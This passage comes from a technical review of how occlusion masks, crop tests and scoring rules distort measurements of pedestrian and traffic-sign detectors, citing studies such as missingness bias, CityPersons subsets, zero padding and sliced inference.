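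Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They studied classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph, rather than detectors. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of squares. A ResNet-50, a common detector backbone, increasingly gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which fit the black squares better than the photograph. With a quarter of the image black, its wrong answers were largely unrelated to the content. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, so lost information can't be the whole explanation.

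Filling the masked area with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black. A blurred copy of the image caused less bias, but it leaked some of the content it was meant to hide. The blur was also weaker than its nominal σ of 10 because its kernel, only 21 pixels wide, cut the Gaussian off at about one σ from the centre. Its spread was closer to that of a full Gaussian with σ of about 5.5.

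Two findings are more encouraging for tests on detectors. The bias shrank when the squares were very large, and a pedestrian test usually has one large mask, not a grid of small ones. The transformer was also less affected than the ResNet, even by ordinary black squares. Because transformers process an image as a set of patches, Jain and colleagues could also delete the hidden patches altogether, and the network's predictions mostly stayed the same.

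One experiment in the same paper is closer to detection. The researchers removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs, blacking them out for a ResNet and deleting their patches for a transformer, and checked whether each network still listed the same other objects. The ResNet's list changed more than the transformer's. Masking one object can therefore change which other objects a network recognises.

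The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. For example, if a grey mask exactly follows a pedestrian's outline, its shape still reveals the pedestrian.

Part of the bias may be a fairly regular shift in the network's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores, fitted so that a masked image gets the same answer as the clean one. The paper calls this surprisingly effective. If that holds up, the scores for a masked image must still contain a good deal of information about the object, even when the top answer is wrong.

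*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) shows that a detector can mistake a plain patch for an object. The researchers pasted grey ovals into 179 street scenes and ran Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, with the prompt "object on the street". It found 162 of the 179 ovals. The prompt is broad enough to cover a grey oval, and a pedestrian detector should be much less likely to put a box around one. Still, the result shows that contrast and edges can be enough for a detection.

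### Real occluders have texture

A flat mask can also make a test too easy. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) hid parts of cars behind smoothly shaped masks filled with flat grey, smoke, foliage or rubble. They then tested how well a classifier that had never trained on partly hidden cars could identify each car as one of 196 types. Foliage and rubble lowered its accuracy more than smoke or grey. Maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier suggest that this happened because it still relied on the visible parts of the car under grey masks, but often focused on the mask when it was filled with foliage or rubble.

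The pattern of the mask matters as well. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) compares solid grey boxes with grey line patterns at matched levels of occlusion, and finds that networks perform worse with the lines. For a pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, one block over the lower half adds a single 40-pixel edge across the body. Horizontal bars 5 pixels high with 5-pixel gaps hide the same area but add 19 such edges, 760 pixels in total, and leave no visible piece taller than 5 pixels. A fence may therefore impair detection more than a low wall that hides the same area.

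These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found flat fills harmful, but both can be right because the comparisons differ. Gijzen and colleagues compared grey with texture, not with true deletion, and they used a transformer backbone and smooth blobs instead of a grid of squares. Together, the results mean that a black or grey rectangle can exaggerate the harm by adding artificial edges, or understate it by lacking the texture of a real hedge. A control patch of the same size can help measure the first error but not the second.

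### The hidden share and the CityPersons subsets

Pedestrian datasets usually describe occlusion by the visible fraction, which is the area of a box around the visible part divided by the area of a box around the whole person. In CityPersons, annotators draw a line from the top of the head to a point midway between the feet, guessing either end if it is hidden. Software turns this line into a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height.

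The visible fraction compares boxes, not pixels, so it can miss some occlusion entirely. If a lamp post 10 pixels wide stands in front of the middle of a person 40 pixels wide, the box around the visible parts still stretches from one shoulder to the other. The visible fraction stays at 100%, although the post hides a quarter of the person's width. Railings and thin branches cause the same problem, and networks handle these broken-up occluders badly.

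Datasets also label occlusion levels differently. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) reports that a person who is 45% hidden counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons and Caltech Pedestrian, but not in EuroCity Persons, where the heavy category starts at 80%. KITTI uses verbal labels such as "difficult to see", without percentages.

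On CityPersons, the usual subsets contain people at least 50 pixels tall and differ in the visible fraction. These are the LAMR scores, in percent, that Feifel and colleagues collected for some of the best detectors up to 2022:

| Detector | Reasonable (65–100% visible) | Bare (90–100%) | Partial (65–90%) | Heavy (0–65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 9.2 | – | – | 36.9 |
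| BGCNet | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| APD | 8.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 46.6 |
| F2DNet | 8.7 | – | – | 32.6 |

F2DNet's LAMR is nearly four times as high on heavily hidden people as on the reasonable subset. Results on the reasonable subset are a poor predictor of results on the heavy one. BGCNet, APD and F2DNet are within 0.1 points of one another on the reasonable subset but differ by up to 14 points on the heavy one. Cascade R-CNN is clearly better than BGCNet on the heavy subset, despite being worse on the reasonable one. Comparing scores across papers requires some care, because Gilroy and colleagues give the heavy category as 35–75% hidden, which leaves out the people who are hardest to detect.

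The gap is between different people, so it doesn't measure the effect of a mask. Those in the heavy subset may also stand in denser crowds or darker places. Feifel and colleagues used per-pixel labels to sort the people in the CityPersons validation images by what hides them. Of the 2,549 people in their categories, 932 were substantially hidden: 438 by other people, 364 by the surroundings and 130 by both.

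When one pedestrian partly hides another, a detector can find both and still discard one. Suppose their boxes are the same size, with width $w$, and one is shifted sideways by a distance $d$. Their IoU is $(w-d)/(w+d)$, which exceeds 0.5 if $d$ is less than a third of $w$. Non-maximum suppression with the common threshold of 0.5 then deletes the lower-scoring box. Masking a pedestrian with a grey rectangle doesn't reproduce this error, because the rectangle produces no competing pedestrian box.

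The reasonable subset also leaves out pedestrians who are important to detect. Feifel and colleagues show a street scene in which the standard evaluation ignores a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle because too little of the person is annotated as visible.

### Seven detectors from 0 to 99% hidden

Gilroy and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of occlusion with less interference from distance, light and weather. They assembled 724 images with 820 people, some hidden by real objects and others by objects the researchers pasted in. Each ten-point band of occlusion, from 0–9% to 90–99%, contains at least 55 people.

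The team estimated how much of the body surface was visible instead of comparing boxes. Software located each person's joints and outline, worked out which body parts were visible, and added up their shares of the body surface. The shares come from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. This at least partly avoids the lamp-post problem, because the estimate doesn't depend on how far the visible parts stretch.

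All seven detectors were pretrained on COCO. Over the whole set, CenterNet had the highest COCO-style AP at 0.533, followed by SSDlite at 0.464. RetinaNet had the lowest at 0.361, and the other four were between 0.398 and 0.412. AP fell as occlusion increased. The number of people detected generally stayed steady until about half the body was hidden and then dropped clearly, though RetinaNet's decline began at about 30%. These detectors are old, so their ranking has little practical value now, but the pattern of decline is still useful.

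SSD and SSDlite found the most people at high occlusion but produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. For one partly hidden person, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, with 88% confidence in the correct one, while SSD returned 84 boxes, with 22% confidence in the correct one. A vehicle with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would have acted on Faster R-CNN's correct box and discarded SSD's. A high count of people found can therefore include many detections that are useless in practice.

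The researchers also separated the 568 people with visible heads from the 252 with hidden heads. Three detectors performed worse in both groups as occlusion increased, and the researchers concluded that the detectors are not biased towards head visibility. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a detector that depends heavily on the head could still decline in both groups. Testing for this bias requires comparing people with and without a visible head at the same level of occlusion, and that comparison is rather unreliable with only 252 people with hidden heads spread over ten occlusion bands.

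A smaller problem with the labels is that Mask R-CNN, one of the seven detectors, also supplied the outlines for estimating occlusion. It then achieved the best score on people more than 80% hidden. The team checked complex cases at very high occlusion by hand, but I would not put much weight on that score.

### Hiding the upper or the lower body

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, tested the position of the mask more directly. They pasted a cardboard box over the upper body of pedestrians in KITTI images, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall over the lower body. They trained three copies of a small YOLO network, one on ordinary full-body boxes, one on the upper halves of those boxes and one on the lower halves. None of the networks trained on the pasted objects. The AP for pedestrians was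 as follows:

| Test images | Full-body network | Upper-body network | Lower-body network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Box over the upper body | 0.791 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Wall over the lower body | 0.817 | 0.823 | 0.638 |

The lower-body network did almost as well as the full-body one on unaltered images, so legs alone seem to be enough to find most pedestrians in them. Each half-body network lost a lot when the mask covered its own half. More surprisingly, the lower-body network also lost almost 0.06 when the mask covered the upper body. The lower body was still mostly visible, so the loss probably comes from the missing surroundings or from the mask itself.

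The two masks reduced the full-body network's AP by similar amounts, but the cardboard box lowered its confidence much more than the wall did. Average confidence fell from 0.844 to 0.704 with the box and to 0.81 with the wall. Confidence dropped by more than 0.5 in 8.3% of the images with the box and 1.0% with the wall, or about 26 and 3 of the 314 test images that contain pedestrians.

Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body is considerably more important for detection. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the occluder as well as its position. A cardboard box and a brick wall differ in texture and shape, and they may hide different shares of the person. Pasting the wall over the upper body and the box over the legs would have shown how much of the difference in detection comes from the occluder.

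AP is an even less reliable guide to lost frames when colour is removed from the images with cardboard boxes. The full-body network's AP fell only from 0.791 to 0.784, while its share of lost frames rose from 8.3% to 26.8%. The upper-body network's AP rose from 0.584 to 0.768 without colour, although its average confidence fell from 0.532 to 0.403. This is hard to believe, and one of these values may be a mistake.

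In one image, the full-body network detected a tiny pedestrian only after the researchers pasted the box on. The added contrast may have triggered a detection in an area the network had previously treated as background. This is only one image, but it fits the idea that a mask is itself an object the network can respond to.

### When a found person counts as missed

The scoring rule can turn a correct detection of a half-hidden person into an error. Suppose an annotator draws a full-body box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around someone whose legs are behind a wall. The detector draws a perfect box around the visible upper half, 40 by 50 pixels. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so

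$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{40\times 50}{40\times 100}=0.5$$

Feifel and colleagues require an IoU greater than 0.5, so under their rule this is both a missed pedestrian and a false positive. Under a rule that accepts exactly 0.5, it is a hit, but a box one pixel shorter is not. In general, a detector that boxes the visible part perfectly gets an IoU equal to the visible fraction, so a small error can push the IoU below the threshold. If 60% of the person is visible and the box is 5 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 2,100 / 4,300 = 0.49, and the person counts as missed.

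COCO-style AP is even stricter. With 70% of the person visible, a box that fits the visible part perfectly passes only five of the ten IoU thresholds when scored against the full-body box.

Whether a detector's box includes the hidden part of a pedestrian depends on the training labels. A detector trained on CityPersons learns to predict a box around the full body, including feet hidden behind a wall. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of each person, so a detector trained on COCO tends to predict a box that ends at the wall. Testing that detector against full-body boxes can count this difference in labeling as detection error.

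This could affect the results of Gilroy and colleagues, whose detectors were all trained on COCO. They do not say whether their annotated boxes cover the whole person or only the visible part. If the boxes cover the whole person, the scoring rule alone would produce a sharp drop in measured performance once roughly half of the person is hidden, close to where they found one. The match would be only approximate, because the share of body surface hidden differs from the share of box area hidden. Scoring the detectors again against visible-part boxes would show whether the scoring rule caused the drop.

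The error categories of Feifel and colleagues partly solve this problem. They class a false positive as a localisation error if it overlaps a real person with an IoU of at least 0.25 and isn't just a well-centred box of the wrong size. The half-body box therefore counts as a localisation error rather than a "ghost" detection, where there is no person, but the person it partly covers still counts as missed.

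The penalty is sometimes fair, because some systems estimate distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming that this is where the feet touch the road. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a box that ends at a waist height of 0.85 metres makes a person 10 metres away appear 23 metres away. The vehicle could then brake too late even though the detector found the person.

### On a sign, a few pixels can change the meaning

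Masking a pedestrian's arm doesn't change what the detector should report, but masking one digit of a speed-limit sign can make the limit unreadable. On a round sign 30 pixels across, with an area of about 707 pixels, a digit 7 pixels wide and 14 tall takes up 14% of the area. If the first digit is masked, the limits 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

An even smaller mask can make one sign look like another. A strip 3 pixels wide down the left side of the 8 hides 6% of the sign, and if the strip is white, like snow, the 8 looks much like a 3. The same strip in black would leave the sign visibly damaged, so the effect of a mask can depend on its fill value.

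A person can still read the number on a sign when the rim is covered, even though a red rim 3 pixels wide makes up 36% of the sign's area. But a system that searches for circles before it classifies anything, like the *DARTS* pipeline, may miss the sign and never read the number. On a give-way sign, the outline carries most of the meaning, so a mask over the centre may do little harm. The hidden share alone is therefore an even worse measure of the harm for signs than for pedestrians. These examples rest on geometry, because neither of the two sign studies below tested a mask of fixed size at different positions on the sign.

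Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, tested whether networks trained on intact signs can recognise partly hidden ones. Volunteers photographed 26 types of sign in real streets, some fully visible and some partly hidden, producing 5,746 pictures. The team used 12 types that had enough pictures. A YOLO11x network trained on 11,000 images of intact signs recognised 95% of fully visible signs and 64% of partly hidden ones, and did particularly badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden. These percentages measure recognition in photographs of signs, not detection in driving scenes.

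Two other networks trained on intact signs, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, recognised 56.25% and 52.08% of the hidden ones. These percentages match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48, so the test set may have been very small. If it had only 48 signs, the two-sign difference is too small to show which network is better.

The researchers then pasted squares, stripes and other shapes onto intact signs, trained YOLO11x and a network of their own on the results, and tested both on real hidden signs. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 82%. They conclude that synthetic occlusion is not an effective substitute for photographs of hidden signs. The published range supports this only in part. It is well below the 96% and 99% that the team reports for its own network and a VGG16 network when their training data included real hidden signs. But the paper doesn't give a separate score for YOLO11x, so readers can't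 tell whether the pasted shapes raised or lowered its earlier score of 64%. The paper also doesn't specify whether photographs of the same sign appeared in both the training and the test data. If they did, the 99% may be too high.

Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, treat occlusion as something for the vehicle's system to estimate. Their system, developed at the chip company Qualcomm, finds signs with a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR). A separate classifier then assigns each sign to one of five occlusion levels. These are the results for the version with DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained without labels, after fine-tuning on signs:

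| Hidden share of the sign | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The classifier is good at telling whether a sign is occluded, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.93 for occluded signs, but much worse at judging how much of the sign is hidden. At the 75% level, it recognises just over a third of the cases. The paper attributes this to the similarity between neighbouring levels and to subjective annotations. If people can't agree whether a sign is half or three-quarters hidden, a test with natural occlusions can't have a very precise severity scale.

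Lazar and colleagues grade readability separately, and this works better. A similar classifier, using only camera images, correctly identifies 92% of readable signs, 89% of unreadable ones and 97% of signs seen from behind. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because three classes are easier to tell apart than five. But readability is closer to the information the vehicle needs, because it depends on which part of the sign is hidden as well as how much.

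The team wants to use the occlusion levels to exclude signs whose defining features are hidden from its evaluation of the detector. This separates the detector's mistakes from cases that no camera could solve, but it also makes the score better than the performance a driver would experience. The most useful result would be the miss rate at each of the five occlusion levels, but the paper breaks down its overall miss rate of 0.49% by weather, road type and time of day, not by occlusion.

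### Masks on the object and masks on the lens

All the pedestrian and sign experiments above put the mask at or near the object. Such a mask is part of the scene, so it grows in the image with the object as the vehicle approaches. Dirt on the lens instead stays at the same pixels and hides whatever is behind it.

The same spot on the lens can therefore hide very different shares of a pedestrian. A round spot 60 pixels across can completely cover a pedestrian 50 pixels tall, but it covers only about 8% of a nearby pedestrian's box measuring 120 by 300 pixels. A test that reports only the masked share of the whole image does not capture this difference. Most people in the images may also be far from the spot, so the average miss rate can be low even if the detector misses everyone behind it.

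A spot on the lens is also far out of focus, which gives it soft edges and often makes it translucent. In the masking formula, $M$ then takes values between 0 and 1. At $M = 0.5$ with a uniform fill, the object keeps half its contrast at every level of detail, from the outline of a sign to the strokes of its digits. A sharp-edged black rectangle reproduces neither the soft border nor the remaining contrast, so results obtained with it don't apply to a dirty lens.

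## Cropping and the loss of context, edges and scale

Cropping deletes everything outside a chosen rectangle. The word covers at least four operations, each with a different effect on a pedestrian or sign. A cut-out keeps one object and discards the scene around it. Truncation cuts off part of an object, as the image border does to a person at the edge of the frame. A zoom crop keeps the middle of the frame and enlarges it. Tiling splits the frame into pieces, runs the detector on each piece and merges the boxes.

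| Operation | Surroundings | Object | Size at the detector's input | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | gone | complete | usually much larger | fills the image |
| Truncation | gone on one side | incomplete | unchanged | at the border |
| Zoom crop | gone at the edges of the scene | complete, except at the new border | larger | farther from the centre |
| Tiling | limited to the tile | complete, except at the seams | often larger | anywhere in the tile |

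Most crop tests change several of these columns at once, so a lower score rarely has a single explanation.

### Enlarging the middle of the frame

Suppose a zoom crop keeps the central 1,024 by 512 pixels of a 2,048-by-1,024 camera frame and enlarges them twofold to fill the frame again. A pedestrian who was 40 pixels tall is now 80 pixels tall, but the enlargement adds no detail because it only interpolates between existing pixels. The finest stripes in the original had a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel and now have 0.25. The enlarged pedestrian has no detail above that frequency, while a pedestrian captured at 80 pixels tall would have some.

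Many detectors shrink the frame before processing it, and cropping first preserves detail that shrinking would lose. If the detector's input is 1,024 pixels wide, a 2,048-pixel-wide frame shrinks by half, and a pedestrian 40 pixels tall becomes 20 pixels tall. A crop that fits the input without shrinking keeps the pedestrian at 40 pixels. *SimPB++* (2026), a detector for vehicles with several cameras, cuts patches around clusters of distant objects from the original high-resolution images. It processes them as extra camera views alongside the full ones, so it keeps the edges of the scene.

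A zoom crop used on its own removes everyone in the outer quarter of the frame on either side. These are often the people nearest to the vehicle, because a person at the kerb moves towards the image border as the vehicle approaches. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, someone 3 metres to the side of the camera's axis stays in the full frame until about 6 metres away but leaves the crop at about 12 metres. A test that counts only the people left in the crop can therefore give a better score to a system that has lost the people it most urgently needs to detect.

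### Cutting a stop sign out of its scene

The best-known cut-out experiment on traffic signs is a by-product of work on adversarial patterns. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed 180 stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They ran a YOLO detector trained on COCO on the full photographs, and then on versions cropped by hand close to the edges of the sign. They also printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed the prints. These are the detection rates for the signs without adversarial changes:

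| Image | First 100 photographs | Last 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 30% | 37% |
| Cropped sign | 11% | 14% |
| Print of the crop, from 0.5 metres | 65% | 67% |
| Print of the crop, from 1.5 metres | 28% | 30% |

After cropping, the detector missed almost two thirds of the signs it had found in the full scenes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the background gives the detector some useful information. They suspect that the signs it had already missed in the full scenes were mostly distant or poorly lit, in which case enlarging them could not help.

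But the cropping also changed the sign's scale. If a sign takes up a tenth of the frame's width and the detector's input is 416 pixels wide, the sign is about 42 pixels wide in the full scene and about 416 in the tight crop. Few training photographs are likely to show a stop sign touching all four borders, so the detector may have failed because of the size alone.

At half a metre, the detector found 65 of the first 100 prints, so at least those crops contained enough of the sign for a detection. Missing information on the sign itself therefore can't explain the 11%. But photographing a print both gives the sign new surroundings and makes it smaller than the frame, so this result can't separate the two explanations. Moving the camera back to 1.5 metres made the print appear three times smaller in similar surroundings, and the detection rate fell from 65% to 28%. A change in scale can evidently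 produce a loss of this order.

Lu and colleagues did not try pasting each sign onto a plain canvas at its original size and position. This would have removed the context and kept the scale, although it would also have introduced the problems of fill values. Their rates are for an early version of YOLO.

Context probably has some effect on detection. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that fast detectors process the image once and read every box from shared feature maps. After many layers, each cell of those maps can depend on the whole frame. When the researchers restricted the later filters of YOLOv2 so that each output drew on a smaller area, accuracy on clean images was poor, but the change also made the network less capable in general.

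Small losses of context seem harmless. Saha and colleagues put a patch covering less than 6% of the image in a corner, away from the objects they scored. A white patch or one filled with random noise did not lower accuracy, but a patch optimised against the detector reduced mean AP from 76.0 to 55.4. Pixels far from an object can therefore affect its detection, though in this test they did so only when optimised as an attack. This result doesn't contradict the one for stop signs, because a tight cut-out removes all the surroundings.

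Systems that crop on purpose must choose how much context to keep. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) detects vehicles in roadside camera images, then uses a second network to estimate each vehicle's footprint from a crop around its detected box. Estimates of the vehicle's centre were best with a 10% margin added to the box, and estimates of its corners were best with 15%. Smaller margins left out useful cues, while much larger ones meant the vehicle took up fewer of the crop's pixels, which reduced accuracy most for distant vehicles.

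### Objects cut by the border, and who counts them

Objects near the image border are harder to detect even in uncropped images. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided COCO images into five concentric zones and computed AP separately for each. The detector GFocal scored 43.8 in the central zone, which covers 4% of the image, and 31.1 in the outermost ring, which covers 36%. Every detector tested did worst in the outermost ring.

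An object's position in the image probably doesn't explain the difference. In their next experiment, they cut 14,976 objects out of PASCAL VOC photographs, scaled them to one size and pasted them in a three-by-three grid on black images. The detector did no better in the middle cell. Objects from the middle of their original photographs were still easier to detect than objects from the edges, wherever they were pasted in the grid.

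Zheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in the objects' appearance that people can't perceive. Truncation seems a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Objects from the edge of a photograph are more often incomplete, and they stay incomplete when pasted elsewhere. The comparison of appearance accounts for class and size but not for whether the border had cut the object.

Truncated objects pose a further difficulty for systems that estimate three-dimensional boxes, because part of the box lies outside the image. *MoCA3D* (2026), which predicts where the corners of these boxes appear in the image, lists truncation as a common cause of failure and says the predicted corners can collapse towards the border. *Vision-based Lifting of 2D Object Detections for Automated Driving* (2025) reports more promising boxes for truncated objects, but shows only a few illustrated examples.

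The score in a crop test also depends on how the tester handles the annotations of objects that the crop has cut. Suppose the left border of the crop runs through a pedestrian's box that is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a perfect box around the part that remains.

| Rule for the annotated box | 24 of 40 columns remain | 16 of 40 columns remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trim the box to the crop | hit | hit |
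| Keep the full box, require an IoU of 0.5 | hit (IoU 0.6) | miss and false alarm (IoU 0.4) |
| Trim the box, but count the person only if the original centre is inside | hit | not counted, possible false alarm |

The full-box rule causes the same problem here as it did for half-hidden pedestrians. Under the centre rule, with 16 columns of the person left, the annotation is removed because the person's original centre is outside the crop, but the centre of the detected strip is inside. A correct detection then counts as a false alarm unless the scoring ignores such boxes.

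Whether to count pedestrians who are mostly cut off by the crop can shift results noticeably. Suppose a crop contains 90 whole pedestrians and slivers of 10 others, and the detector finds 81 of the whole ones and 2 of the slivers. Recall is 83% if the slivers count and 90% if they don't. A published loss of a few points under cropping is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how cut-off pedestrians were counted.

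### Why a new border can create a blind spot

A crop can also make a detector miss an object without removing anything relevant. Convolutional layers compute each cell of a feature map from a small neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3 cells. Cells at the border lack neighbours on one side, so most networks surround the map with a ring of zeros, called zero padding.

Padding an image with zeros distorts a filter's output near the border. For example, if every cell in an area holds a 6, a filter that averages a three-by-three block returns 6 in the interior. At an edge, three of the nine cells are zeros and it returns 4, and in a corner it returns 2.67. The next layer adds new zeros and also averages in these lowered values, so cells one step further from the edge drop to 5.33, and the distorted strip widens with every layer.

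Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, found the problem in a traffic-light detector that gave a small light a high score in one frame and missed it completely in the next, after the vehicle's movement had shifted the light slightly up or down the image. To find the cause, they fed the network an all-zero image. The first layer's feature map was uniform, but the second layer's had a rim one cell wide. The rim thickened from layer to layer, and by the eighth it had started to spread inwards as lines.

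These lines biased the detector's output towards "background" in a band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light inside the band scored 7%. Moving the whole scene up or down restored a high score.

Strides can make a filter cover the padding on one side of the map but not the other. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two cells at a time and so halves the map's width and height. On a row of 224 cells with one zero added at each end, a filter three cells wide starts on the left-hand zero but stops at the last real cell, so it never covers the right-hand zero. With 225 cells, it covers both zeros. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five image classifiers on inputs of 225 instead of 224 pixels, without adding any picture content, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

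Replacing the zeros with mirrored values from the map and retraining the traffic-light detector raised its AP from 49.6% to 57.0% at an IoU of 0.5, and from 3.7% to 8.4% at the stricter IoU of 0.75. The zero padding had apparently made the placement of the boxes less accurate too. The detector is old and small, but *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) argues that units responding to the padding are probably present in the vast majority of models trained with constant padding, which remains in use because it gives better scores on familiar data.

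Cropping puts a border next to objects that were in the middle of the frame and moves them into or out of any blind band. The width of the crop also determines whether the padding is even.

### One pixel to the left

Strides also make a network sensitive to very small shifts. If a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps every second position, the response is kept for a wheel at column 100 but lost for one at column 101. Five strides of 2 multiply to 32, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to reproduce the same responses. In two dimensions, that is 1 in 1,024 of all possible shifts.

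Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by a single pixel changed a classifier's answer in up to 30% of cases. In three of the networks, moving the crop window by one pixel changed 6% to 7% of answers, while moving a shrunken picture by one pixel on a black background changed 18% to 20%. Neither method isolates the effect of the shift, because two crops one pixel apart contain slightly different content at their borders, and a black surround is itself unusual.

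In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested detectors on COCO images surrounded by black, so that shifting an image would not cut off any objects. They placed each image in four positions no more than one pixel apart, then looked for the combinations of positions that gave the best and worst AP50 over the whole dataset.

| Detector | Unshifted AP50 | Worst | Best | Gap |
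|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gap is an upper limit on the effect of chance, since it comes from choosing the luckiest or unluckiest position for every image. An ordinary crop shifts all images more or less at random, so the effects should largely cancel out in the average, though not for a single pedestrian in a single frame.

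Slightly blurring the feature maps before each stride, which removes detail that the coarser grid can't hold, reduced the gap by about 30%. Random crops during training are apparently not enough, since CenterNet was the only one of the three trained with them and had the largest gap, although it also differs in how it removes duplicate boxes. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, and proposes a design that is less sensitive to them, so far for classification.

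Part of any measured shift effect can come from the scoring. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved a model's output boxes by one pixel without changing the detector. Mean AP fell by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A crop test has to convert boxes back to full-frame coordinates, so a rounding error in that step can be mistaken for a weakness of the detector.

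### Random crops and the distance of cars on KITTI

Cropping can do more harm to a detector that estimates distance from a single camera, because it relies on the size and vertical position of objects in the image. If a zoom crop doubles a car's height in pixels, the car appears to be half as far away, unless the system also accounts for the doubled effective focal length.

Lian, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, tested two such detectors on KITTI images with random crops. A crop narrows the apparent field of view of the camera. They padded the missing area so that the cars kept their vertical position, which means that the correct distances stayed the same. To locate the errors, they also replaced all but one of the estimated quantities with the true values. The figures are AP for cars in the easy category, at a three-dimensional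 IoU of at least 0.5:

| Quantities the detector estimates | M3D-RPN, original | M3D-RPN, cropped | CenterNet, original | CenterNet, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.3 | 40.2 | 49.9 | 38.8 |
| Depth only | 55.6 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
| Dimensions only | 99.1 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| Position only | 98.9 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 94.2 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from errors in estimated depth. The detectors still estimated the cars' size and position in the image mostly correctly, but their distance estimates changed even though the cues for distance had not. Lian and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks extract position from the padding, which the crop had moved. The missing scenery may also have contributed, and the test can't separate the two effects.

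Rescaling the images lowered AP more than cropping did, to 31.3 for M3D-RPN and 23.3 for CenterNet. A zoom crop both crops and rescales, so it would probably hurt these detectors more than either change alone. The researchers also trained the detectors on cropped, rescaled and otherwise altered images with corrected distances. This reduced the loss from cropping to 6.7 points for M3D-RPN and 1.5 for CenterNet.

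These figures cover only cars, and a car counts as missed if the detector finds it but places it too far away. They can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians a two-dimensional detector would miss in the same crops.

### Tiles and selective crops

Tiling avoids most of the losses described so far but requires more computation. With tiles of 640 by 640 pixels that overlap by at least 128, a frame of 2,048 by 1,024 needs eight tiles. Together they contain 16 times as many pixels as the same frame shrunk to 640 by 320. The overlap has to be wider than the objects, or a large pedestrian near the vehicle may be cut off in every tile. Computation grows with the number of tiles, so *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) tries to limit it by slicing only where objects are likely.

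The benefit of tiling is partly an effect of scale. Studies usually compare tiles with a single pass over a shrunken image, but Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, gave the single pass a higher resolution. On the drone photographs of VisDrone, one pass at 2,048 pixels beat a pass at 1,280 pixels plus tiles by 2.8 to 3.5 AP points for every detector they could train at the higher resolution. On satellite and aerial images several thousand pixels wide, which were too large for their graphics card's memory in a single pass, tiling did better, provided the detections were merged well. Driving frames are closer in size to the drone photographs, though a vehicle's computer may impose a tighter limit than a laboratory's.

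Tiles must be merged carefully because an object at a seam can be detected twice. If one tile contains a whole car and its neighbour contains 41% of it, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.41. Non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both, and the fragment becomes a false alarm. Becker and colleagues therefore give less weight to predictions near a tile's inner border and combine the tiles before deciding on boxes. Padding also adds errors at the seams. In an experiment on aerial images, *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) found that zero padding raised the rate of wrongly labelled pixels at tile edges by as much as 35%.

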